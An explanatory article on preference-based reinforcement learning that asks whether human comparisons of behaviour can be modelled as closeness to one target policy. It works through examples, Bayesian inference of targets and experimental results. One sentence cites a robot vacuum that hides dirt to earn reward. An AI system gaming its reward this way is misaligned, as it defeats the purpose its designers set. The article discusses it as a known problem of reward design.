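# Can human preferences over behaviour be modelled as closeness to a single target policy?

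## What does it mean to say that preferences track a target policy?

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to behave from human comparisons. A person repeatedly watches two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. An algorithm infers from these choices what the person wants and trains the system to do it. This inference requires a model of how the person chooses. Most algorithms model the person as adding up points for what happens in each piece of behaviour and preferring the higher total. A few instead model the person as having a particular way of behaving in mind, a *target policy*, and preferring whichever behaviour is closer to it. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli built a learner on this second model in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012).

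### A robot with three speeds

Suppose a robot carries parcels along a hospital corridor, driving at speed 1, 2 or 3 at each step. The *state* is what the robot can sense at that moment, such as whether the corridor is clear or crowded, and the *action* is the speed. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, the robot's policy might be to drive at speed 1 when the corridor is crowded and, when it is clear, at speed 2 with probability 0.9 and speed 3 with probability 0.1. A language model is also a policy, with stretches of text as states and words or whole responses as actions. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces from a starting state, and a *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory. As long as the corridor stays clear, we can write a three-step segment as three speeds, so 2, 2, 3 means two steps at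 speed 2 and one at speed 3.

A *reward function* assigns each state and action a number for how good it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, and an algorithm searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) defines an *optimal* policy as one that does at least as well as every other policy from every state.

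The hard part is writing the reward function, and *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives four reasons why. First, a learner may collect the reward without doing the job. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points when its camera sees no dirt can cover the dirt up. Second, the reward has to both define the goal and guide an untrained learner towards it, and designers struggle to balance the two. Third, some outcomes, such as the death of a patient in a cancer-treatment problem, deserve a penalty of minus infinity, but this breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite number. Fourth, when several things matter, such as prompt delivery and the comfort of passers-by in the corridor, nobody may know how much of one is worth giving up for another.

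People can judge some behaviours that they cannot demonstrate, so demonstrations cannot always replace a reward function. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. Wilson and colleagues start with experts who can recognise the behaviour they want, or something near it, but would struggle to produce it. In a *pairwise comparison*, a person only has to say which of two segments is better. This is also quick. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds to compare two clips of one to two seconds each, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. In some domains, people found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

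Judges can compare single actions, single states or whole trajectories. Wirth and colleagues consider trajectories the least demanding for the judge, who can see outcomes instead of having to predict them. The algorithm must then work out which of the many steps led to the preference. It helps if both trajectories start in the same state, since a judge may prefer a robot's run down an empty corridor to one down a crowded corridor mainly because of the corridor, not the driving. Wilson and colleagues require a common starting state. Christiano and colleagues do not, and report that their method works without it.

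### From a score to a probability

A judge who compares the same pair twice may give different answers. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) based a method of measurement on this inconsistency. Thurstone assumed that an observer's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next. The further apart two items are, the less often this variation reverses their order. A preference model of this kind needs a score for each behaviour and a rule that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one behaviour is preferred to the other.

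Suppose the judge wants speed 2 throughout, and a segment loses one point for every unit by which its speed departs from 2 at each step. Segment A, with speeds 2, 2, 3, scores −1. Segment B, with speeds 1, 2, 3, scores −2. The *Bradley–Terry rule* makes each score positive by raising *e* to it, and then takes A's share of the total:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^{-2}} = \frac{0.368}{0.368+0.135} \approx 0.73$$

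So the judge picks A about 73 times in 100. Scores of −11 and −12 would give the same rate, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect about two dozen justifications for this rule, which Zermelo devised for chess in 1928 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952. One of them concerns odds. If the odds of A over B are 2 to 1, and the odds of B over C are 3 to 1, then the odds of A over C should be 6 to 1. Only the Bradley–Terry rule has this property for every trio. Another justification comes from the psychologist Luce, after whom the rule is also called the Luce choice rule. He proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing one option over another do not change when other options are added or removed. A judge who picks speeds 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3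 must then pick speed 2 over speed 3 with probability 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, when speed 1 is removed.

The *normal-error* or *probit* rule goes back to Thurstone. Here the judge perceives the difference between the scores with an error that follows the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and she prefers A whenever the difference she perceives is positive:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B}{\sigma}\right)$$

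Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and σ is the standard deviation of the error. Wilson and colleagues set σ = 1 in their experiments, which gives Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 for the robot example. In the simplest version of Thurstone's law, each item has its own error with a standard deviation of 1. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, and the probability drops to Φ(0.71) ≈ 0.76.

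Most of the gap between 73 and 84 per cent arises because the two rules scale the score difference differently. Multiplying the difference by 1.7 before applying the Bradley–Terry rule raises its result to 85 per cent. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two rules usually agree closely when fitted to the same data, and *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) uses Bradley–Terry partly because it is easier to compute. The rules differ in how often they predict mistakes when one option is clearly better. At a score difference of 4, the probit rule predicts about one wrong answer in 32,000, and the rescaled Bradley–Terry rule one in 900. Real judges make mistakes more often than either rule predicts, however large the difference. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the judge answers at random, which caps the probability of any preference at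 95 per cent.

### The assumption in three claims

The *single-target assumption* is the claim that one fixed target policy, plus random error, accounts for all of the judgements. It bundles together three claims that can fail separately:

1. A target exists, in the sense that some policy accounts for what the judge prefers.
2. The target is the same for every judgement, from the first comparison to the last, and for every judge whose answers the learner pools.
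3. Judgements fall off with separation: the judge prefers the behaviour nearer to the target, and does so more reliably the larger the gap.

A judge's preferences track a target policy when her judgements are the same as if she were comparing each segment with what one particular policy would have done. She need not be able to describe that policy or carry it out. Some preferences don't meet this condition. For example, someone who hates jolts but has no view about how fast a hospital robot should go can rank many pairs of runs without favouring any one speed.

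A single target policy can prescribe different actions in different states. A judge who wants speed 2 in a clear corridor and speed 1 in a crowded one therefore has one target. If the judge wants speed 2 in a clear corridor on Monday but speed 3 there on Friday, after a week of watching the robot brake safely, the target has changed. Pooling answers from a nurse and a porter who want different speeds also mixes two targets. Thurstone recognised this problem when he extended his law from one observer to many. He thought the extension safe for practical purposes provided that prejudices did not split the group "in some curious way".

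Whether preference falls with distance from the target depends on how distance is measured. A judge whose target for a robot is speed 2 may dislike speed 3 far more than speed 1, because a fast robot can hurt someone and a slow one is only late. Her judgements do not fit if distance is measured in units of speed, since both speeds are one unit from the target, but they may fit well if it is measured in harm.

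The literature contains three measures of closeness to a target policy. The *distance model* compares behaviour with the target's actions step by step, so the segment 1, 2, 3 is two units from a steady speed of 2. The *probability model* ranks behaviours by how probable they are under the target. If the target drives at speed 2 with probability 0.8 and at each other speed with probability 0.1, then 2, 2, 3 has probability 0.064 and 1, 2, 3 has probability 0.008. The *regret model*, from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), measures how far the behaviour falls short of acting optimally, so a burst at speed 3 may add little regret in an empty corridor and a lot in a crowded one.

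### A hidden target or a hidden reward

*SP3O* (2026) observes that most work on learning from preferences instead assumes that the judge has a hidden reward function, adds up the reward over the steps of each segment, and prefers the segment with the larger sum. Christiano and colleagues put the two sums into the Bradley–Terry rule and trained a neural network to find the rewards that best predict the judge's answers.

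Suppose the corridor has a hidden reward of 0 for each step at speed 1, 1 for each step at speed 2 and 0.5 for each step at speed 3. Segment A now earns 2.5 and segment B earns 1.5. The difference is 1, as before, so the Bradley–Terry rule again gives 73 per cent. Repeating this comparison could never distinguish a judge who adds up these rewards from one who measures distance to speed 2, but comparing 1, 1, 1 with 3, 3, 3 could. Both of these segments lie three units from the target, so the distance judge picks each half the time. The adding judge sees totals of 0 and 1.5, and picks the faster segment 82 per cent of the time.

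The two assumptions overlap. Christiano and colleagues describe the model of Wilson and colleagues as one whose reward function *is* the distance to an unknown target, and the scores of −1 and −2 above worked the same way. The assumptions differ in what the learner tries to find. If it finds a target, which specifies what to do, the robot only has to copy it. A reward function specifies what is good, so the robot still has to plan, and for that it needs to know where each action leads. Driving fast, for example, may earn a high reward now but leave the robot stuck behind a trolley later.

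One also cannot recover the reward from the target. Rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5 for the three speeds make speed 2 the best choice, and so do rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0, at least when speed has no later consequences. The missing information can matter when circumstances change. Wirth and colleagues point out that a reward-like score does not depend on how the environment responds to actions, so it carries over easily to new settings, while a score for long-term prospects is tied to one optimal policy. A target policy seems to have the same limitation. If the hospital polishes its floors and speed 2 now causes a skid, the old target is out of date, but a reward for parcels that arrive intact still applies.

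People may not add up rewards when they judge a segment. An, Zuo and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* that a judge may attend to one part of a segment and ignore the rest. They also found that reward models trained on preferences often failed to match the true reward of a simulated task. These points count against a simple sum of rewards, but they give little support to the distance model, which also adds up over steps and would miss selective attention just as badly.

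### Learning the policy first, or the utility first

Wirth and colleagues classify the methods of their day by what the learner estimates from the comparisons. The learner can estimate a policy directly, or it can estimate a preference model, which predicts which of two actions the judge would favour in a given state. It can also estimate a *utility function*, a numerical score for behaviour (most commonly a learned reward function), and then look for a policy that scores well. Of the fifteen entries in their overview table, two are for policies, two for preference models and eleven for utility functions.

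A method can learn a policy directly without assuming any target. Of the two entries under that heading, only the one by Wilson and colleagues relies on closeness. The other, by Busa-Fekete and colleagues, keeps a pool of candidate policies, asks the judge to compare runs from two policies at a time, and ranks the policies by how often their runs win. It needs no measure of distance, but it cannot reuse old answers, because each new pair of policies requires new comparisons. Using closeness reduces the number of questions, since every answer bears on every candidate target at once, but someone has to supply a sensible distance. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) argue in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that the plain geometric distance used by Wilson and colleagues restricts their method to low-dimensional problems with continuous states.

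Once the learner has a utility, it can score new behaviour without going back to the judge, which helps to explain the eleven entries. Abdelkareem and colleagues add that learning a policy directly can take a great many samples. But errors in the utility pass into the policy, and Wirth and colleagues concede that nobody knows in general how a good fit to the preferences relates to the quality of the resulting policy.

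An and colleagues later returned to closeness for this reason. Their method assumes that a desirable policy lies closer to the preferred segment than to the rejected one. At each step, it measures the distance between the recorded action and the action the policy in training would take in the same state. It then averages these distances over each segment and uses the negated averages as scores in the Bradley–Terry rule. Because only the difference between the averages counts, a policy could drift away from both segments without being penalised, so An and colleagues give the distance to the rejected segment a smaller weight. With between 100 and 500 human judgements per task, the method matched or beat rivals that learn a reward first on every simulated control task they tried. It does not fit neatly under one of the survey's headings, because it first trains a preference model on the human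 answers and uses that model to label many more pairs. The result is evidence that closeness works as a training signal, but it is weaker evidence about how people judge behaviour, since An and colleagues never tested whether the people who supplied the labels were comparing the segments with a target.

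## How does a learner recover a target from judgements of closeness?

The judge never states her target, so a learner has to infer it from her answers. Wilson and colleagues do this with Bayes' rule. They start with a probability for every policy that could be the target. Each answer raises the probability of the policies that made it likely and lowers the probability of the others. They use closeness to a policy to calculate how likely each answer would be if that policy were the target.

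### From two runs to an answer

A query consists of two trajectories that start in the same state and last for the same number of steps, usually far fewer than the full task takes. The judge picks the one that is more like what her target policy would have done from that state. The learner generates the trajectories with a simulator that can start in any chosen state and run any policy.

The calculation begins with the dissimilarity between two trajectories. At each time step *t*, we take the distance between the two states *s*, add the distance between the two actions *a*, and sum the results over the whole snippet:

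$$f(\xi_i,\xi_j)=\sum_{t}\Big(\lVert s_{i,t}-s_{j,t}\rVert+\lVert a_{i,t}-a_{j,t}\rVert\Big)$$

Here ξᵢ and ξⱼ are the two trajectories, and the double bars stand for ordinary geometric distance. Because states count as well as actions, an early departure from the target adds more distance than a late one. Suppose the parcel robot's state is its position in the corridor, and the target is a steady speed of 2. Starting from 0, the target reaches positions 2, 4 and 6. A run at speeds 2, 2, 3 reaches 2, 4 and 7, so it is one unit off in speed and one in position, for a total of 2. A run at speeds 3, 2, 2 reaches 3, 5 and 7, so it is also one unit off in speed but three in position, for a total of 4.

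The target policy may involve chance, in which case it can produce many different runs from the same state. Wilson and colleagues therefore average the dissimilarity over all of them:

$$d(\xi,\theta^*)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(\xi,\xi^*)\big]$$

θ* stands for the numbers that define the target policy, and ξ* for a run that it produces. If the target drives at speed 2 with probability 0.9 and at speed 3 with probability 0.1, a single step at speed 2 differs from the target's speed by 0.1 on average, and a step at speed 3 by 0.9. So even a run that always takes the target's favourite action has a dissimilarity above zero. This does no harm, because only the difference between the two trajectories enters the last step, which is the probit rule:

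$$P(\xi_1\succ\xi_2)=\Phi\left(\frac{d(\xi_2,\theta^*)-d(\xi_1,\theta^*)}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose the first trajectory has a dissimilarity of 1.2, the second has 2.0, and the noise σ is 1. The difference is 0.8, and Φ(0.8) is about 0.79, so the judge picks the first trajectory about 79 times in 100. If the dissimilarities were 1.2 and 1.3, she would pick it only about 54 times in 100.

### What one answer is worth

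Suppose only two policies could be the target, and both are equally likely at the start. If the first candidate is the target, the two trajectories have dissimilarities of 1.2 and 2.0, as above. If the second candidate is the target, the numbers are the other way round. The judge picks the first trajectory. That answer has a probability of 0.79 under the first candidate and 0.21 under the second, so Bayes' rule gives the first candidate a new probability of

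$$\frac{0.5\times0.79}{0.5\times0.79+0.5\times0.21}=0.79$$

A second query that separates the candidates equally well, with an answer that again favours the first, raises this to

$$\frac{0.79^2}{0.79^2+0.21^2}\approx0.93$$

A third such answer would raise the probability to 0.98. If the second answer had been the opposite, the probability would have returned to 0.5. A mistake by the judge therefore cancels one correct answer but does not rule out the true target.

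Some queries are less informative. If both candidates give an answer the same probability, that answer doesn't change the odds between them. If their dissimilarities differ by only 0.1, one answer for the first candidate raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.54. Reaching 0.93 would then take 17 more answers for the first candidate than against it. Even if the first candidate is the target, only 54 per cent of the judge's answers favour it, so a lead of 17 takes a little over 200 questions on average. With a difference of 0.8, the learner needs a lead of two, which takes three or four questions.

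### Searching through many policies

In the experiments of Wilson and colleagues, a policy scores each action by a weighted sum of features of the state and chooses among the actions by the Luce choice rule. The weights define the policy. There are between 12 and 100 of them, depending on the task, and each can take any value, so the candidate policies form a continuous space instead of a list of two.

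Before any answers arrive, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. This *prior* makes policies with very large weights improbable. After a set of answers D, the probability of a policy θ is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of every answer so far:

$$P(\theta\mid D)\propto P(\theta)\prod_{q\in D}\Phi\left(\frac{d(\xi_q^-,\theta)-d(\xi_q^+,\theta)}{\sigma}\right)$$

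After the judge prefers ξ⁺ to ξ⁻ in query q, the learner's updated distribution over policies is called the *posterior*. It has no simple formula, so Wilson and colleagues draw samples from it with Hybrid Monte Carlo. The current policy is like a ball on a landscape where probable policies lie in the valleys. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, lets it roll, and then accepts or rejects the place where it stops, using a rule that makes the sampled policies follow the posterior in the long run. Following the slope leads to probable policies much faster than jumping at random would.

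To find the slope, the algorithm needs to know how the dissimilarity changes when a weight changes. It runs the candidate policy N times in the simulator and computes

$$\nabla_\theta\, d(\xi,\theta)\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}f(\xi,\xi_l)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{l,t}\mid s_{l,t})$$

The inner sum shows which changes to the weights would make run *l* more probable. Runs far from ξ count for more, so a change that makes distant runs more probable increases the estimated dissimilarity. The environment's transition probabilities do not appear because they do not depend on the weights, so the simulator only has to produce runs.

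At the end, the sampled policy with the highest posterior probability becomes the learner's policy. No planning or reinforcement learning follows.

### Choosing what to ask

Most pairs of trajectories a learner could show are uninformative, so Wilson and colleagues propose two ways to select informative ones. Both require the designer to provide plausible starting states.

In *query by disagreement*, the learner draws a starting state and two policies from the posterior, and estimates how dissimilar their runs from that state would be. If the dissimilarity exceeds a threshold, the judge sees one run from each policy. Otherwise the learner tries another state and pair. If too many attempts fail, it uses the pair with the most dissimilar runs. Wilson and colleagues set the threshold so that Φ(threshold/σ) is 0.95, which makes it about 1.64 when σ is 1. If one of the two policies were the target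 and involved no chance, a judge would pick its run 95 per cent of the time when the dissimilarity was at this threshold. The rule also spares a human judge from comparing two runs that look alike.

*Expected belief change* generates a set of queries and estimates how much an answer to each would change the posterior. In the example with two candidates, an answer to the strong query moves the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.79 and 0.21, a total change of 0.58. An answer to the weak query moves them to 0.54 and 0.46, a total change of 0.08, so the learner asks the strong one. In general, the learner does not know which answer it will get, so it calculates the change for each possible answer and weights it by that answer's probability under the current posterior. It can do this by reweighting its existing sample of policies, but the rule is still about ten times slower than query by disagreement.

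### Four control tasks and a programmed expert

Wilson and colleagues compared these two rules with random queries on four standard simulated tasks. In a random query, the runs come from two policies drawn from the prior. The learner never saw a reward, but the researchers used one afterwards to measure how well the learned policy performed.

| Task | What the target policy does | Weights | Benefit of selecting queries |
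|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | Swings a two-link robot into a handstand | 12 | Slight: random selection needs only 25 queries |
| Mountain Car | Rocks an underpowered car out of a valley | 16 | Large: 50 selected queries match more than 500 random ones |
| Cart-Pole | Balances a pole on a moving cart | 12 | Large |
| Bicycle | Keeps a bicycle upright for 30,000 steps | 100 | Slight |

The learner found the target in all four tasks, however it chose its queries. The figure of 50 queries for Mountain Car comes from expected belief change, which did slightly better than query by disagreement in every task except the bicycle. Random queries did badly in Mountain Car and Cart-Pole because large regions of the policy space produce nearly identical behaviour. Two policies drawn at random often gave runs that were hard to tell apart, as in the weak query of the worked example, and later queries tended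 to resemble earlier ones.

The bicycle result is partly due to how Wilson and colleagues set up the task. From most positions the bicycle spirals out of control whatever the rider does, so different policies look the same. The researchers therefore started every query close to balance, where a poor policy can soon be recognised, and lengthened the runs to 300 steps, which is still only a few seconds of riding. With these choices, even random queries were informative. In a less familiar task, a designer might not know which starting states to use.

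The expert answering these queries was a program, not a person. It was given a hand-designed target policy, measured how much each run differed from it, and answered with random error as the model prescribes. The experiments therefore tested whether the algorithm can recover a target from a judge that behaves exactly as the algorithm assumes. This was worth testing, since the sampling could have failed or the queries could have revealed too little about the target, but it gives no evidence about whether people judge behaviour by closeness.

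Christiano and colleagues adopted the earlier work's way of asking questions, but noted that its "synthetic" feedback came from its own Bayesian model. They said it was unclear whether the method could work with real human feedback or extend to complex tasks. They also doubted that a learner could always sample sensible starting states. In a task with many dimensions, a state picked at random may be unreachable. They too used a programmed judge, which always chose the segment with the higher true reward, but they also had people judge the same tasks and could compare the two.

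A human judge may also measure dissimilarity differently from the learner. This problem did not arise with the programmed expert, which used the learner's own formula. With a person, the learner would fit the answers using a guessed measure, and Wirth and colleagues object that a good guess requires a lot of knowledge about the task.

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) gives conditions for recovery that do not involve a distance. It analyses a learner that starts with recorded comparisons and counts how often each state appears in preferred and in rejected trajectories. If the rater is close to an expert and there are enough comparisons, the counts separate the states that an optimal policy visits from those it does not. This proof, too, assumes a particular model of how the rater answers.

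### Training a policy on closeness

An and colleagues point out that the older method is hard to use with existing recordings, because both trajectories in a query must start in the same state and come from the policy in training. Their method, Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization, works with a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. In symbols, its average distance between a policy's actions and the recorded ones is

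$$d(\pi,\sigma)=\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{t=0}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[\lVert\tilde a-a_t\rVert\big]$$

Here σ is a segment with steps numbered from 0 to k, and ã is an action drawn from the policy π. The states come from the recording, so an early departure is not counted again at later steps. The runs 3, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3, which had dissimilarities of 4 and 2 above, are now equally close to a steady speed of 2, because each is off by one unit in one of its three steps. Training also needs no simulator, because it doesn't depend on where the policy's own actions would have led.

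Where Wilson and colleagues keep a distribution over possible targets, An and colleagues keep a single policy and adjust it. For a preferred segment σ⁺ and a rejected segment σ⁻, training tries to raise the score

$$s=\log\frac{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)}}{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)}+e^{-\lambda\, d(\pi,\sigma^-)}}$$

The smaller weight λ, which lies between 0 and 1, stops the policy from drifting away from both segments. Suppose the policy is at a distance of 0.5 from the preferred segment and 1.0 from the rejected one, and then drifts to distances of 2.5 and 3.0. Without λ, the fraction stays at 0.62. With λ = 0.5, it falls from 0.50 to 0.27, so drifting lowers the score. At λ = 0, the rejected segment would have no effect and the method would only imitate preferred segments. In tests on one dataset, An and colleagues found that they needed λ, but its exact value did not matter much.

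The 100 to 500 human labels per task affect the policy only through the preference model, which labels the pairs used for training. This model is a neural network that compares 100-step segments, and it contains no target or measure of distance.

When the network was trained only on the human answers, its predictions sometimes differed greatly for segments that overlapped almost completely, which no person could have told apart. An and colleagues therefore added a *smoothness* penalty, which pushes the predicted preference between two such segments towards 50 per cent. This penalty is unrelated to closeness to a policy, which matters when interpreting the results below.

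### How well the method did

The tests used three groups of simulated tasks. In the Gym tasks, a simulated body has to move forward without falling. In the pen tasks, a robotic hand with 24 controllable joints manipulates a pen. In the kitchen tasks, a robot arm has to do four jobs in order, such as opening the microwave and moving the kettle. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert one, and each figure is an average over five training runs. The main comparison method, Preference Transformer, learns a reward from the same human labels and then uses it in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

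| Tasks | Closeness method | Best rival that learned only from preferences | Best learner given the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym, six datasets | 78.8 | 67.8 | 85.1 |
| Pen, two datasets | 75.7 | 48.0 | 52.6 |
| Kitchen, two datasets | 51.0 | 44.1 | 54.7 |

An and colleagues count some narrow losses as comparable results. On three of the six Gym datasets, a version of Preference Transformer scored slightly higher than their method, by 42.3 to 40.8 and 109.8 to 108.6 with one learning algorithm, and by 52.8 to 50.9 with another. About four-fifths of their method's average lead on Gym comes from two datasets with a one-legged hopping robot, where Preference Transformer's results varied widely between training runs. On one of these, with 200 labels, the robot trained with Preference Transformer learned to stand still.

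The kitchen result is weaker than it looks in the table. In an appendix, a method that imitated only the best tenth of the recorded trajectories scored 53.4 on one of the two kitchen datasets, against 49.4 for the closeness method. In another comparison, adding the smoothness penalty to Preference Transformer raised its kitchen average from 44.1 to 49.4, close to the closeness method's 51.0. Much of the advantage on the kitchen tasks therefore seems to come from better prediction of preferences rather than from training on closeness. On the pen tasks, the same penalty raised Preference Transformer's average only from 48.0 to 51.8, compared with 75.7 for the closeness method.

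An and colleagues also tried the method on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Human raters preferred its responses to those of the original model in 69.7 per cent of 300 trials, compared with 66.7 per cent for standard training on a learned reward. The difference is about nine responses, which could easily be chance. (Direct preference optimization, the better-known method with a similar name, uses probabilities instead of distances.)

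### Why a high score says little about the judge

The pen results show most clearly that how well a learner performs is a separate matter from how accurately it models the judge's preferences. The closeness method scored 75.7 on the pen task and the best learner given the true reward scored 52.6, so better knowledge of what the judge wanted cannot explain the lead. An and colleagues suspect that standard algorithms struggle to estimate the value of actions when there are 24 joints to control. Staying close to good recorded behaviour avoids that problem, regardless of what the judge had in mind.

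They also trained on answers from a program that picked the segment with the larger total true reward. The program had no target policy and measured no distances. The closeness method still had the best average, and its results were similar to those with human labels. The results with human labels therefore cannot show that the people were measuring closeness.

The instructions to the human judges support the same conclusion. An and colleagues labelled one of the Gym robots themselves, following written guidelines. They preferred the robot that moved further forward, and chose the steadier one when both did about equally well. For the kitchen, the guidelines favoured the robot that completed more of the required jobs, then the one that did fewer irrelevant jobs. These rules describe results, and someone can apply them without knowing how a particular joint should move at a given moment. A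 policy that satisfies the rules will often be closer to the preferred segments, which may be all the method needs.

Testing the assumption itself would require predicting new human answers. For example, experimenters could separately fit a target and a reward function to half of a person's comparisons, then see which better predicts the other half. The most informative pairs would be those on which the two models disagree, such as 1, 1, 1 against 3, 3, 3 in the corridor. The analysis would also have to allow for errors in the labels, which Wilson and colleagues modelled but An and colleagues say they did not.

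### What has become of the idea

Reward learning has improved on the same tasks since 2023. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward from a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. The basic version of this method averages about 87 over the six Gym datasets in the table above, compared with 78.8 for the closeness method. The figures come from separate experiments, and the labels and training settings may differ, so they don't establish which method is better. But they weaken the original argument that rewards learned from preferences are too inaccurate to use.

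A comparison of two actions gives little information about the right action. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) objects that many different policies can satisfy the same ordering of two actions. If a judge prefers speed 1 to speed 3, for instance, her target could be any speed below 2. The paper's method uses a teacher's corrections to define a set of acceptable actions. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that paired recordings give no way to evaluate actions outside the recorded data. A learner can still compute a distance for such an action, but nobody has judged it.

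Several recent methods learn from segments without measuring distance to a policy. *PAWS* (2026) learns how much better each action is than the usual one, and gives more weight to whole segments that score well. *SP3O* adjusts the policy directly in the direction that makes preferred segments more likely. According to its analysis, segments should be neither too short nor too long, because either increases the error in the estimated direction. Wilson and colleagues set the length of their queries by hand, at 10 or 300 steps.

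Action distance survives in robotics, where it solves a practical problem. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, train a robot arm while a person watches and takes over when it goes wrong. Each takeover supplies a pair: the person's action, which counts as preferred, and the action the policy would have taken in the same state. One part of the training signal is

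$$\lVert\bar a-a^{\text{human}}\rVert^2+\frac{1}{\lVert\bar a-a^{\text{policy}}\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

Here ā is the policy's average action and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training reduces this sum, which pulls the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. The first term grows whenever the policy moves away from the person's action, so the policy cannot move away from both actions without penalty, and the formula needs no λ.

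Liu and colleagues considered comparing the log-probabilities of the two actions instead, but found this unsuitable for policies that become more certain as they learn. Suppose a policy's actions follow a normal distribution with mean 2, and the two actions are 2.5 and 3. With a standard deviation of 0.5, their log-probabilities differ by 1.5. With a standard deviation of 0.05, they differ by 150, although the actions' distances from the mean are the same. Such large differences make training unstable.

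On five tasks with a real robot arm, the method had an average success rate of 82.5 per cent, compared with 58.0 per cent for a leading method that also learns from human takeovers. On the hardest, an assembly task, it succeeded 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10.0 per cent. These gains come from the whole method, which also lowers the estimated value of the actions that led up to a takeover. The person in these experiments shows the robot what to do and never compares two behaviours. Her action is a direct sample of her own policy, so treating it as the target requires a weaker assumption than inferring a target from comparisons.

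In other recent systems, a designer uses closeness to produce the labels. *JevVLA* (2026) adjusts robot controllers that act on camera images and written instructions. When there is no record of which action succeeded, it labels the action nearer to a demonstration as preferred. In *DAPPER* (2025), a simulated annotator measures which of two behaviours of a four-legged robot has features nearer to a preset target. *EmbodieDreamer* (2025) trains on pairs of trajectories using squared differences between predicted and recorded actions, but a cost function ranks the trajectories. As in the 2012 experiments, a program gives the answers, so they are not evidence of how people judge.

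*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) replaces the single target with a set of desired trajectories. It considers scores that never rise as a trajectory moves further from this set. Under its assumptions, training a policy to raise such a score, with an algorithm that also rewards keeping some randomness, brings the policy closer to the set of optimal policies. The designer can then accept several quite different ways of doing a task well without choosing one as the standard.

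## Which judgements can be written as closeness to one target?

New human answers can test the single-target assumption only if some possible answers would contradict it. Which answers would do so depends on how we measure distance. If we can choose any measure, the assumption is compatible with every consistent judge's answers, but once we fix the measure, it rules out some ordinary preferences.

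### Any consistent ranking fits on a line

If a judge is consistent, so that she never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, she can rank any list of behaviours from best to worst. We can then place the target at 0 on a line, her favourite behaviour at 1, her second favourite at 2, and so on. In every comparison, she prefers the behaviour nearer to the target. This works whether she cares about noise, punctuality or the robot's colour, because the positions depend only on her ranking.

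The same method also reproduces how often she makes each choice. Suppose a reward function predicts her answers, and no behaviour has a reward above 10. If we set each behaviour's distance from the target to 10 minus its reward, a reward of 7 becomes a distance of 3 and a reward of 6 becomes a distance of 4. The rewards and the distances both differ by 1, so the Bradley–Terry rule still gives a 73 per cent chance that she chooses the first behaviour. Comparisons therefore cannot distinguish a judge with this reward function from a judge who chooses by distance from this target.

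A careless definition of closeness makes the model rule out even less. *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* (2016) points out that under one looser definition in the literature, every set of rankings counts as closeness in two or more dimensions. If the target is at the centre of a circle and all the options are on its edge, the options are equally far from the target, and the looser definition allows any preference between equally distant options.

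The distance model therefore predicts nothing unless someone chooses the distance measure before looking at the answers. Its predictions also depend on which policies can be the target, since the point 0 on the line need not correspond to anything a robot can do. Wilson and colleagues fixed both the measure and the possible targets, but said that more sophisticated measures would fit into their model just as easily.

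### A judge who dislikes the middle speed

Suppose we now measure distance by the gap in speed at a single step. At speed 2, the robot keeps pace with people walking and gets in their way. At speed 1 they overtake it, and at speed 3 it soon leaves them behind. A judge therefore prefers both speed 1 and speed 3 to speed 2. The first preference requires a target below 1.5, and the second requires one above 2.5. No speed meets both conditions, so the learner has to treat one of her preferences as a mistake. A reward function can represent both by assigning 1 to speeds 1 and 3, and 0 to speed 2.

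Voting theorists know this pattern well. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) describes it as a *valley*, an option that a person ranks below its neighbours on both sides. A ranking without valleys is *single-peaked*, a concept Duncan Black introduced in 1948 for votes on quantities such as tax rates. A politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20 per cent would normally prefer 40 per cent to 70 per cent. People choosing a site for a polluting factory have the opposite kind of preference, because they want it as far from home as possible.

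Whether a ranking has a valley depends on the order of the options along the line. If we rearranged the speeds in the order 1, 3, 2, the judge's preferences would be single-peaked. With the order fixed, four of the six possible rankings of three speeds are single-peaked. For ten speeds, 512 of about 3.6 million are.

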